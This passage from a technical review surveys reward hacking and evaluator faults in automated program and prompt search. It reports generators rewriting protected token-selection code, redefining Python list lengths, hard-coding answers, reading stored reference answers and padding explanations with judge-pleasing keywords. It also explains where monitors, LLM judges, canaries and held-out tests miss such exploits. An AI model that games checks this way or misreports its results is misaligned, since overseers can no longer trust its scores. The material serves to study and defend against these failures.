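A longer search then failed in almost the same way. Comments in the starting program marked the token-selection code as off limits. After 1,073 iterations, the best candidate combined the same three measures of a token's importance as the researchers' own best policy, which none of the four earlier searches had managed. It scored 90.7, within about half a point of that policy in a test that required discarding 83% of the tokens. By iteration 1,264, a candidate that scored 95.6 had replaced it, but the generator had rewritten the protected code and removed the token cut, as in the earlier failure.

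OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't tell the generator about the protected code, and the part of OpenEvolve that applies edits didn't enforce the markers. This fault produced a false score and led the search to abandon a good candidate for a broken one. Poudel and colleagues went back to the program from iteration 1,073 and reported it as the run's result. It is a single result because the other two long searches stalled early.

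The evaluator now treats a policy's output as invalid, instead of giving it a low score, if it has the wrong number of tokens, repeats a token or lists one that doesn't exist. The rule is looser for policies that keep or discard whole blocks of neighbouring tokens, because blocks rarely add up to the exact budget. Those policies must return real tokens without repeats, and the same number for each text in a batch. A policy that keeps everything would meet these conditions, so the protection works only if the search can't change the code that selects the blocks. Poudel and colleagues also propose a direct check for policies that keep everything.

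Smaller violations would have been much harder to notice. The researchers' best policy scores 91.4 when it keeps 17% of the tokens and 84.6 when it keeps 12%, so a candidate that kept 17% instead of 12% might gain almost seven points and be mistaken for a real discovery.

### Google DeepMind's searches for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults in searches with AlphaEvolve. The first affected a search for a better *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 probe designs, and the evaluator trained a probe for each one and measured how often the probe missed attacks or flagged harmless requests.

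A probe's training starts from random numbers, which can affect how well the same design performs. The evaluation did not initially account for this, so the search kept some designs because of a lucky start. Kramár and colleagues believe this explains a large early drop in validation error. The evolved designs improved less on the test data than the validation results had suggested. To reduce the noise, the researchers had the evaluator train each design several times from different random starts.

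This was the winner's curse, not reward hacking, and the search still produced a good probe. In the final comparison, which weighted the errors differently, the starting design had a test error of 3.53% and the evolved design 2.53%. A probe designed by the researchers had an error of 2.64%, and its difference from the evolved probe is well within chance. The 2.53% may be slightly too low, because the search used some long texts of a kind that the main comparison reserves for testing. However, the evolved design also did well with another model and other data.

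The reward hacking occurred in a separate search, in which Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that writes test attacks. They needed these attacks to measure how well their probes and other monitors hold up. An attack should count as successful only if it gets past the monitor and draws a harmful answer from the model. In early runs, the evaluator also counted a missing answer as a success, so some candidates scored well because the model returned nothing. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing answer as a failure, and their final prompt raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve have encountered similar exploits.

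They say surprising failures of this kind are common, but don't give a count. They usually start with a small run and track some measures that AlphaEvolve isn't optimising. If those measures lag behind the optimised score, they look for the reason before starting a larger run.

Late in the probe search, the best programs also contained harmless comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect that one of their own prompts, which asked for crazy ideas, was the cause. Comments don't affect how a probe performs, so selecting programs only by error doesn't filter them out, even when they make the code harder for a person to understand.

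### Evaluators misled by what they read

Dharna and colleagues' collection includes an account from Mikayel Samvelyan, a researcher on Rainbow Teaming. This 2024 project searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that the model's developers could find its weaknesses first. The search used MAP-Elites, the method in AlphaEvolve's database, to build an archive of varied prompts. The evaluator, a reward model, estimated the probability that an answer was unsafe, and the search tried to raise it.

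Nothing separately checked whether the reward model's estimate was right. The search came to favour prompts unlike anything in the target model's training data, because these often confused it. But they were just as unlike the reward model's training data, and the reward model began to classify safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. Gao and colleagues had suggested the same cause for overoptimisation in chatbots.

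The team replaced the reward model with a judge that compares answers, and Samvelyan reports that this judge was harder to fool. This may be because a comparison cancels any error that affects both answers equally. Suppose a strange style of prompt adds 30 points to the apparent danger of every answer. The judge can still correctly rank the answers to two such prompts, but it would go wrong when comparing one of them with the answer to a plainly worded prompt. Samvelyan gives no figures for the size of the improvement.

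ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, had a similar problem. One language model wrote puzzles and their solutions. After the system verified that the code was correct, a second model read it and listed the skills the puzzle required. The system sorted puzzles by these lists and tried to fill its archive with every combination of ten skills.

In a test that started with only three puzzles, the model that wrote new puzzles began adding comments that listed impressive skills. The model that labelled the puzzles copied these lists, even when the code was a simple, unrelated script. Most of the archive appeared to fill up, although the puzzles were much less varied than their labels. The ACES team fixed this by removing the comments before the labelling model saw the code. Neither this account nor Samvelyan's explains how the researchers first noticed the problem.

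### A default value that rewarded a broken prompt

The remaining cases come from Wahi's field report on prompt loops in commercial use. An early prototype tuned the instructions of a language model that rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. The evaluator calculated the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the model's ratings and those of human experts.

The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the model wrote prose with no ratings. The program that extracts the ratings found none and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken prompt.

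A constant guess can beat a biased rater on this measure. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and an overly generous model rates them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The model is off by 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. A flat 3 is off by 1, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. But the model's ratings still place the best program above the worst, which a flat 3 can't do. Checking whether the ratings rise and fall with the experts' would have exposed the problem, and so would counting the unreadable answers.

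Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this mistake, but the field report also lists it among the changes that automatic checks stopped. The two claims are hard to reconcile.

The software around the evaluator could also reject good work. One new prompt called for a list of findings, but the scoring program was written to handle a single record. It crashed on the generator's answers, even though they were correct and properly formatted as a list. The loop then either stopped or gave the prompt 0% and went back to the old one, depending on how it handled the crash.

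Another rule checked whether the generator had quoted the right passage from a contract. It counted the words that the quotation and the reference passage shared, divided that by the number of words in either, and required at least 0.5. If the reference has 40 words and the generator quotes only the 18 that matter, the result is 18/40, or 0.45, and the answer fails. Wahi notes that human reviewers often shorten passages this way too. A loop that optimised this measure could raise its score by quoting irrelevant text, although Wahi doesn't report this happening.

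### Faulty labels

The loop that deleted correct tax rules also began with a silent default. The import program recorded a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. Comparing the comments with the labels could have revealed the fault before the loop started.

In this loop, a wrong label caused the optimiser to remove rules that the generator also needed for other agreements. The new prompt then scored better because the generator no longer flagged the violation that was missing from the label. In a single evaluation, the wrong label would have affected only one case's score.

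Another faulty reference answer, in a set of 47 contract cases, required the generator to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious violation. This was the case writer's mistake, and no sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer. The generator passed the case anyway, which exposed its reliance on stored answers. Without access to them, the reported score on the set fell from 100% to 68.1%.

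### Copying the judge's vocabulary

The judge was supposed to check whether an explanation meant the same as the reviewer's, but it favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser could satisfy it with a stock passage.

In another of Wahi's cases, a generator and a human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The generator's reason was that the contractor couldn't control and deliver the target, and the reviewer's was that it belonged in a different kind of contract. The judge failed the generator's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If a judge fails sound explanations that lack the right phrase and passes empty ones that contain it, adding the phrase is the easiest way to raise the score.

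The stock passage raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but these figures probably rest on very few explanations. Each set that Wahi used for grading explanations has at most 19 cases. If each rate comes from one run on one set, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13. No number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the judge must have graded a different number of explanations the second time, perhaps passing 12 out of 15. Luck alone is unlikely to produce such a large rise, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

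Judges also misjudged which faults mattered. One contract clause contained an illegal minimum term of 36 months with automatic renewal, as well as a stray semicolon. The generator correctly reported the term as the main violation, but the judge failed the answer because it hadn't mentioned the semicolon. A human expert disagreed with the verdict. An optimiser given that verdict as feedback might have added an instruction to look for punctuation errors.

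### How far to trust the production cases

All of these production cases come from one author, Wahi, who describes internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Nine of the ten test sets concern legal and commercial documents, and most contain fewer than 20 cases. Every model belongs to one proprietary family, so the faults may be more common in that family than in others. The pass rates come from single runs. Wahi says repeating an unchanged run usually moved the result by at most one case, but on the smallest set one case changes the pass rate by 11 percentage points.

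The field report also argues for Wahi's own system of safeguards, which gives Wahi a reason to choose striking failures. Nobody has independently replicated the results. Wahi also wrote the theoretical companion paper, so its agreement with the field report isn't separate evidence.

The mechanisms are more convincing than the figures. Any loop that replaces missing ratings with a default of 3 can reward a broken prompt, whichever model it uses, and so can any loop whose import program records missing information as "compliant". The keyword case depends more on the particular judge, but Rainbow Teaming and ACES, both by other teams, also report language models being misled by the text they were assessing.

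### Four kinds of fault

The table sorts the cases in which a fault raised the score, or would have rewarded a wrong answer.

| Kind of fault | Case | What the evaluator rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | KV-cache policies | Keeping every token |
| Missing check | Test attacks on Gemini's monitors | Getting no answer |
| Missing check | Prompt for rating code | Unreadable answers, recorded as a 3 |
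| Faulty label | Missing tax clauses | Overlooking the violation |
| Faulty label | Full stop in a contract | Reporting punctuation as a serious violation |
| Judge preference | Explanations of contract defects | Certain keywords |
| Judge preference | Rainbow Teaming | Prompts that confused the reward model |
| Judge preference | ACES | Lists of skills in comments |
| Access to answers | Set of 47 contract cases | Repeating stored answers |

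The search for Gemini probes fits none of these groups, because its problem was luck in the measurements. Some of the other cases could fit two. ACES lacked a check that the comments matched the code, but the immediate cause of its failure was that the second model treated the comments as accurate. In the longer KV-cache search, the generator also changed code it should not have been able to access, which resembles access to stored answers, but the false score still depended on the missing token count.

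A more accurate judge might have prevented the three failures in the judge-preference group, but it would not have prevented the other six, which came from faults in the scoring code, the reference answers or what the system could read. Simple rules in the scoring code would have prevented three of those six: counting the tokens, treating a missing answer as a failure, and rejecting a rating that the program can't read.

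## What human review and automated checks catch

Rules that count tokens or reject unreadable ratings are easy to add once someone knows that a search can exploit their absence. In most of the recorded cases, people added them only after a failure. Faults that nobody has thought of yet are harder to find. People can look for them by inspecting results, and loops can use held-out tests, second models and fixed rules.

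Evidence on how well these checks work comes from user interviews, logs of deployed systems, and tests on small sets of known cases. Interviews and logs record the faults a check caught, but usually not the ones it missed. Tests on known cases can estimate how much a check misses, but the solutions tested usually don't come from a search that selects for passing the check.

### Mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve

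Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The participants were faculty and senior researchers in the United States and Europe, and some of them rarely wrote code. They chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Bäuerle's team interviewed them, read their messages to the development team, and logged the setup and results of each experiment.

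AlphaEvolve generated and selected programs without human approval during a run, sometimes for days. The mathematicians reviewed the results and the evaluator between runs. Most began with a short description of the problem and let an assistant write the first program and evaluation function. They corrected these after quick tests, then often launched a short exploratory run and restarted it with changes before starting a long one. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking" because the participants worked out what they wanted by seeing what AlphaEvolve did with their first attempt.

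In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible. It quickly found an easy solution and then stalled, because the score didn't show whether a new idea was getting closer to a better one. A developer suggested giving credit for using fewer cuts to slice most of the edges. The mathematician warned that slicing 99% of them can be a very different problem from slicing all of them, so the developer proposed a large penalty for each missed edge. The original score was accurate, so checking it for errors would have found nothing. Improving it required knowledge of both the problem and how AlphaEvolve searches. Because the new score also rewards incomplete solutions, it helps to separately track the best score among solutions that slice every edge, as one participant wanted.

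Reward hacking was common. One candidate defined its own type of list and changed how Python calculated its length. Such a list can hold three items but have a reported length of a million. AlphaEvolve couldn't edit the evaluation function, but that didn't prevent the hack if the function relied on this reported length. Copying the output into an ordinary list before counting the items would prevent it.

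The participants rarely found such problems by reading code, because a program could be more than 1,000 lines long. Instead, they looked at score charts, pictures and the mathematical objects that the programs produced, and they often knew roughly what answer to expect. This worked less well for telling luck from progress, and one participant couldn't tell whether a result came from an interesting new strategy or a lucky configuration.

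Before each run, a language model called the *critique agent* scanned the setup for patterns that had led to hacks in earlier work. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was effective at finding common problems, but that new hacks still often emerged during runs. This is unsurprising, because the agent checked the setup rather than the candidates and worked from a list of known patterns. They don't report how many problems it caught or missed, and they acknowledge that the evidence for several of their tools is limited. The assistant that wrote the evaluators could also cause faults. One participant said that when asked to update one function, it sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

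The study is qualitative and comes from Google DeepMind, which develops AlphaEvolve. Participants could ask the development team for help and had no strict limits on computing, so people working alone might find fewer faults. The study also had no control group of unsupervised runs on the same problems. It is good evidence that experts find hacks that a list of known patterns doesn't cover, but it can't show how many they missed or how much their supervision improved the results.

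### Held-out tests

Held-out tests are the usual automatic check for overfitting. In Wahi's largest suite, the loop worked with 81 contract cases and held out 19. One optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases and 10.5 on the 19. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence. This is the only result for which the field report defends a claim that improvements carry over to new cases.

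The gains were nine of 81 cases and two of the 19 held-out cases. Repeating an unchanged run usually moved a result by at most one case, so a gain of two is only slightly more than noise. If exactly two held-out cases had changed, each in a random direction, there would be a one in four chance that both improved. The close match between the percentages also means little, because one case fewer or more would have made the held-out gain 5.3 or 15.8 points.

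Smaller sets show even less. If a new prompt breaks one case in ten, a random held-out set of four cases has a 66% chance of containing none of the broken ones, compared with 43% for a set of eight and 14% for a set of 19. The chances of missing a prompt that fixes one case in ten are the same. Wahi's loop warns of overfitting whenever the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, so with four to eight held-out cases it will often flag a real improvement as overfitting.

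Wahi's rules skip the held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases. Seven of the ten suites are that small, although the field report also describes held-out sets of four to eight cases as the norm outside the largest suite. A larger held-out set would make the overfitting check more sensitive, but it still wouldn't expose the keyword trick.

### A second model that inspects candidates

A loop can also have another model read each candidate and look for signs of cheating. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) built this check into Vesper, a code-search system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Vesper's coding agents write programs, run them and correct errors before submitting a candidate, and each agent works in a folder that also contains the evaluation code. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent inspects the program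 and rejects it if it seems to exploit the scoring. Rejected programs can't become parents.

The test task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, scored by the sum of the radii. Each search could use up to 40 million tokens, and in half of the searches the agents could consult a record of earlier attempts. The table gives the best result of two runs for each combination.

| Model writing the programs | Record of earlier attempts | Candidates rejected as hacks | Best score with detection | Best score without detection | Best score without detection, after removing scores above 3 |
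|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |

A score of 10 billion is impossible because no circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, so the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than 13. With detection, no impossible score got through.

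Ishibashi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that detection improved the stronger model's search. After they removed every score above 3, the searches without detection did at least as well in all four comparisons. Inspecting candidates uses tokens that could otherwise be used to generate more programs. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no record of earlier attempts, detection reduced the number of programs from 452 to 338. A one-line rule against impossible scores would have been enough here. But such a rule requires a known limit, and it would have missed a hack that scored 2.7.

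They also conclude that more capable models hack more often. The evidence comes from only two models on one task, and nobody checked whether the rejected programs were hacks. The detector was itself GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so it may have missed hacks by the weaker model. But the weaker model's searches produced no impossible scores even without detection, so it probably produced few blatant hacks.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared LLM judges with human reviewers. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with test files that the agents could read and edit, and kept up to ten more tests per problem hidden. Each agent attempted each problem once, so this was not a prompt loop, but the agents cheated in ways that a loop could reward, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program.

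The AI judges assessed 308 submissions from two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Human reviewers classed 12 of these submissions as reward hacking. On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes, and GPT-5 flagged one legitimate solution as a hack. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some correct answers or contain errors, every judge missed at least two hacks.

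These are good results, but the agents' reported rates imply that only four of the hacks were on clearly specified problems. The reviewers also focused on submissions that an automatic method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every method missed would probably not count as an error. Judges may do worse on larger programs. Gabor and colleagues cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, on which judges were much less accurate on bugs from real software projects.

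The hidden tests added little to what the judges found. Across three agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were rough shortcuts, and the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual input. Three other shortcuts by Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test.

Hidden tests may be more useful in a prompt loop because some of the hacks they couldn't identify had already failed the visible tests, and a loop would discard those for their low scores. On the clearly specified problems, only two submissions passed the visible tests by hard-coding answers. Both failed a hidden test, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

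A detector accurate enough for counting hacks may not be accurate enough for a search. Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 hacks. At that rate, a detector that caught 26 hacks during a search would probably have missed about five more, and a single missed hack can mislead a loop that keeps the highest score. The problem may also get worse as the search continues, because the hacks that the detector misses are the ones that become parents.

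### Fixed rules and separate roles

Persuasive arguments don't affect fixed rules, which also take almost no computing to run. Wahi built such rules into a prompt loop called PROCTOR, which divides the work among several models. One diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of these models can run tests or change the saved prompt. A coordinating agent does both, but it may apply only edits that have passed the rules and the Teacher's review. This means no part of the system can both propose a change and apply it.

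The rules reject an edit if it does any of the following:

- adds more than one worked example;
- changes more than two instructions, or five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring;
- tells the generator to read files, search or run commands;
- leaves the prompt unreadable to the surrounding program, or changes the required output format.

A rejection overrides the Teacher's approval. If an edit passes, the coordinating agent applies it and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate falls, the loop sends the newly failed cases back for another attempt, and after three failed attempts it restores the old prompt.

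Over about 50 rounds on the ten suites, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the generator to use files or commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The generator passed a test case that should be impossible to pass | 1 |

Nine of these are clearer catches than the other four, although Wahi describes them all as corrupted or harmful changes that the safeguards stopped. The two rejections for extra examples may only reflect a mismatch in the rules, because the optimiser's instructions allowed up to three examples and the limit was stricter. The last two entries, the placeholder rubric and a faulty test case that later became a standard check, seem to be incidents that led to the safeguards. The log doesn't show how many harmful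 edits got through.

The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Some of the smaller drops could be noise, but that one is not. A reviewer who only reads an edit can easily miss how it will change the generator's answers. Rerunning the cases shows the change, as long as the evaluator is sound. Restoring the old prompt whenever the score fell would not have stopped the keyword trick, because that edit raised the score.

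It isn't clear that telling the optimiser which cases it broke leads to better edits. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini on a legal classification task, giving the optimiser a report on the effects of the previous edit in five runs and no report in another five. An average of 3.1 examples changed between right and wrong in each round with the report, compared with 5.2 without it. But test accuracy fell by more than five points either way.

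Reviewing the text is still useful because counting edits or examples can't reveal some faults. The Teacher looks for copied phrases and for rules that fit only the training cases. For example, a 12-month limit on a contract's term might come from a published standard, or the optimiser might have inferred it from three failed cases. The wording could be identical, but only a limit from the standard is likely to hold for new contracts. A person or a model has to find out where the number came from, since a fixed rule against specific numbers would reject the limit either way.

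The Teacher is also an LLM judge, and the optimiser can learn to satisfy it. The optimiser keeps the Teacher's earlier objections during retries, so the third draft may be a better edit or just better suited to the Teacher. Wahi limits the retries partly for this reason.

In the one run with full token counts, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing an edit used about 15,000 tokens, while running the 100 test cases used about 45 million. Even a review ten times as long would add little to the total. None of the safeguards rejected anything in that run.

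### Removing the answers and planting impossible cases

The agents that scored 100% on the 47 contract cases had read stored answers from earlier runs. The same thing happened on five smaller suites. Agents without access to files had pass rates between 35.3% and 88.9% on the six suites.

Removing file access prevents this directly, but four cases then timed out because one prompt still told the generator to open a reference file and it kept trying. Adding an instruction not to use files fixed two of them when it was placed lower in the prompt. Moving the instruction to the top and wording it to take priority fixed all four.

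A test case that can't be passed honestly helps detect whether a generator has access to the reference answers without anyone knowing. Wahi calls it a *canary*, after the security practice of planting a fake password and treating any attempt to use it as a sign of an intruder. A case could pair a sound contract clause with a reference answer that names an invented violation. A generator that relies only on the clause should fail, so a pass suggests that it has seen the reference answer.

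In a separate theoretical paper, Wahi treats a passed canary as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating, because an ambiguous case or a faulty evaluator could produce the same result. Canaries also need to stay out of the main score, or the loop would reward an answer that nobody wants. They don't help against a generator that copies only some of the answers, or against exploits that don't involve stored answers, such as the keyword trick.

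### Repairing the judge

If the judge is at fault, one response is to give it better instructions. Wahi tried this over six rounds with a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. The table gives the number of the judge's ratings that exactly matched the reference ratings, and the average distance between the two sets of ratings.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Share | Average error |
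|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on ratings for memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning steps | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on ratings for faults in interface code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric in rounds 2 to 5 never produced more exact matches than the original. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric alone and changed only the order of the judge's output, so that it wrote its reasons before its rating instead of after. Exact matches rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A plausible explanation is that a language model writes its answer in order, so reasons that come after a rating can't influence it. The faulty GSM8K prompt, which asked for the answer before the working, had the same problem.

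The size of the gain is uncertain. It is five repositories compared with round 5, which had the worst results of all, but only three compared with the original rubric. Each figure seems to come from a single run, though the average error also fell to its lowest level, which makes pure luck less likely.

Only 15 of the 54 reference ratings came from people, so the results mostly show how closely one model's ratings matched another's. Those ratings can match and still be wrong if both models give too little weight to the same fault.

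Better agreement wouldn't necessarily make the judge safe to optimise against, since it may still have rare weaknesses that a search can find. According to Wahi, no fixed rule solves the problem of a judge that ranks trivial faults above serious ones, or of one that rejects sound explanations for lacking a standard phrase. The field report proposes dividing the judge's work among four roles: one to establish the facts, two to argue for and against the code, and one to decide. A confirmed serious memory leak would automatically limit the robustness rating to 2. Nobody has tested this design yet.

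### Matching checks to failures

Each check catches some kinds of failure and misses others. The table omits averaging several judges because averaging reduces the effect of one judge's errors but can't reveal an error they all share.

| Check | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of results and the evaluator | Unsuitable goals, faulty labels, results that make no sense | Exploits with plausible results, small losses of accuracy |
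| Reading the new prompt | Openly stated exploits, copied answers, deleted rules | Sensible-looking instructions with harmful effects |
| New cases with the same evaluator | Overfitting | Faults in the evaluator |
| A second model that inspects candidates | Hard-coded answers, obvious manipulation of the score | Disguised exploits, mistakes that both models make |
| Limits on edits and examples | Large rewrites, copying many examples at once | A single harmful instruction, gradual copying |
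| Output-format check | Unreadable answers and changed formats | Wrong answers in the correct format |
| Restoring the old prompt when the score falls | Losses that the score measures | Changes that raise the score by exploiting it |
| Canary | Use of stored answers | Exploits that don't use stored answers |

The table leaves out some safeguards because they prevent failures rather than detect them. Requiring separate permissions to propose and apply edits stops a model from applying its own, and removing file access takes away one way to cheat. Asking the judge to give reasons before its verdict may reduce its errors, but won't reveal the ones that remain.

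The deleted tax rules show why one check is rarely enough. The edit was small and kept the output format, and the score went up, so human review was the only check in the table well placed to catch it. A reviewer could have noticed that the new prompt no longer mentioned tax.

### Comparing loops with and without human review

No published study seems to have run the same prompt loop with and without human review and measured the difference in overfitting or reward hacking. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) reports the closest comparison, in which 16 social-media users created personal filters for online content. Each participant tried an automatic prompt optimiser and a version that let them choose which mistakes to fix, correct their own labels and select among the new prompts. All of them preferred the version with these controls for revising a filter, and they found its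 changes easier to understand. The filters performed about equally well with both.

The versions also differed in how they wrote prompts. The version with human input made targeted changes to individual rules, while the automatic version could rewrite the prompt freely. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of human approval. With 16 participants, it could also have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

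Other studies compare people with automatic systems but don't have the people review the systems' work. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) compares hand-tuned and automatically written descriptions of nine tools used by a commercial agent. The two sets performed about equally well, and for one tool the automatic method took 3.8 minutes, compared with 120 minutes by hand.

In *Context Over Compute Human-in-the-Loop Outperforms Iterative Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Interview Answer Quality* (2026), people helped a model improve 50 interview answers. All 50 reached the required standard, compared with 46 without their help, but the people contributed personal details that the model couldn't have known.

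*PaperClaw* (2026) describes a system that carries out research and writes papers. It reports that an LLM judge gave a score of 7.0 to both a paper from an autonomous run and one from a run with human guidance. The two papers were on different topics, so the equal scores don't show whether the guidance improved the research. They also don't show whether either paper exploited the judge's weaknesses.
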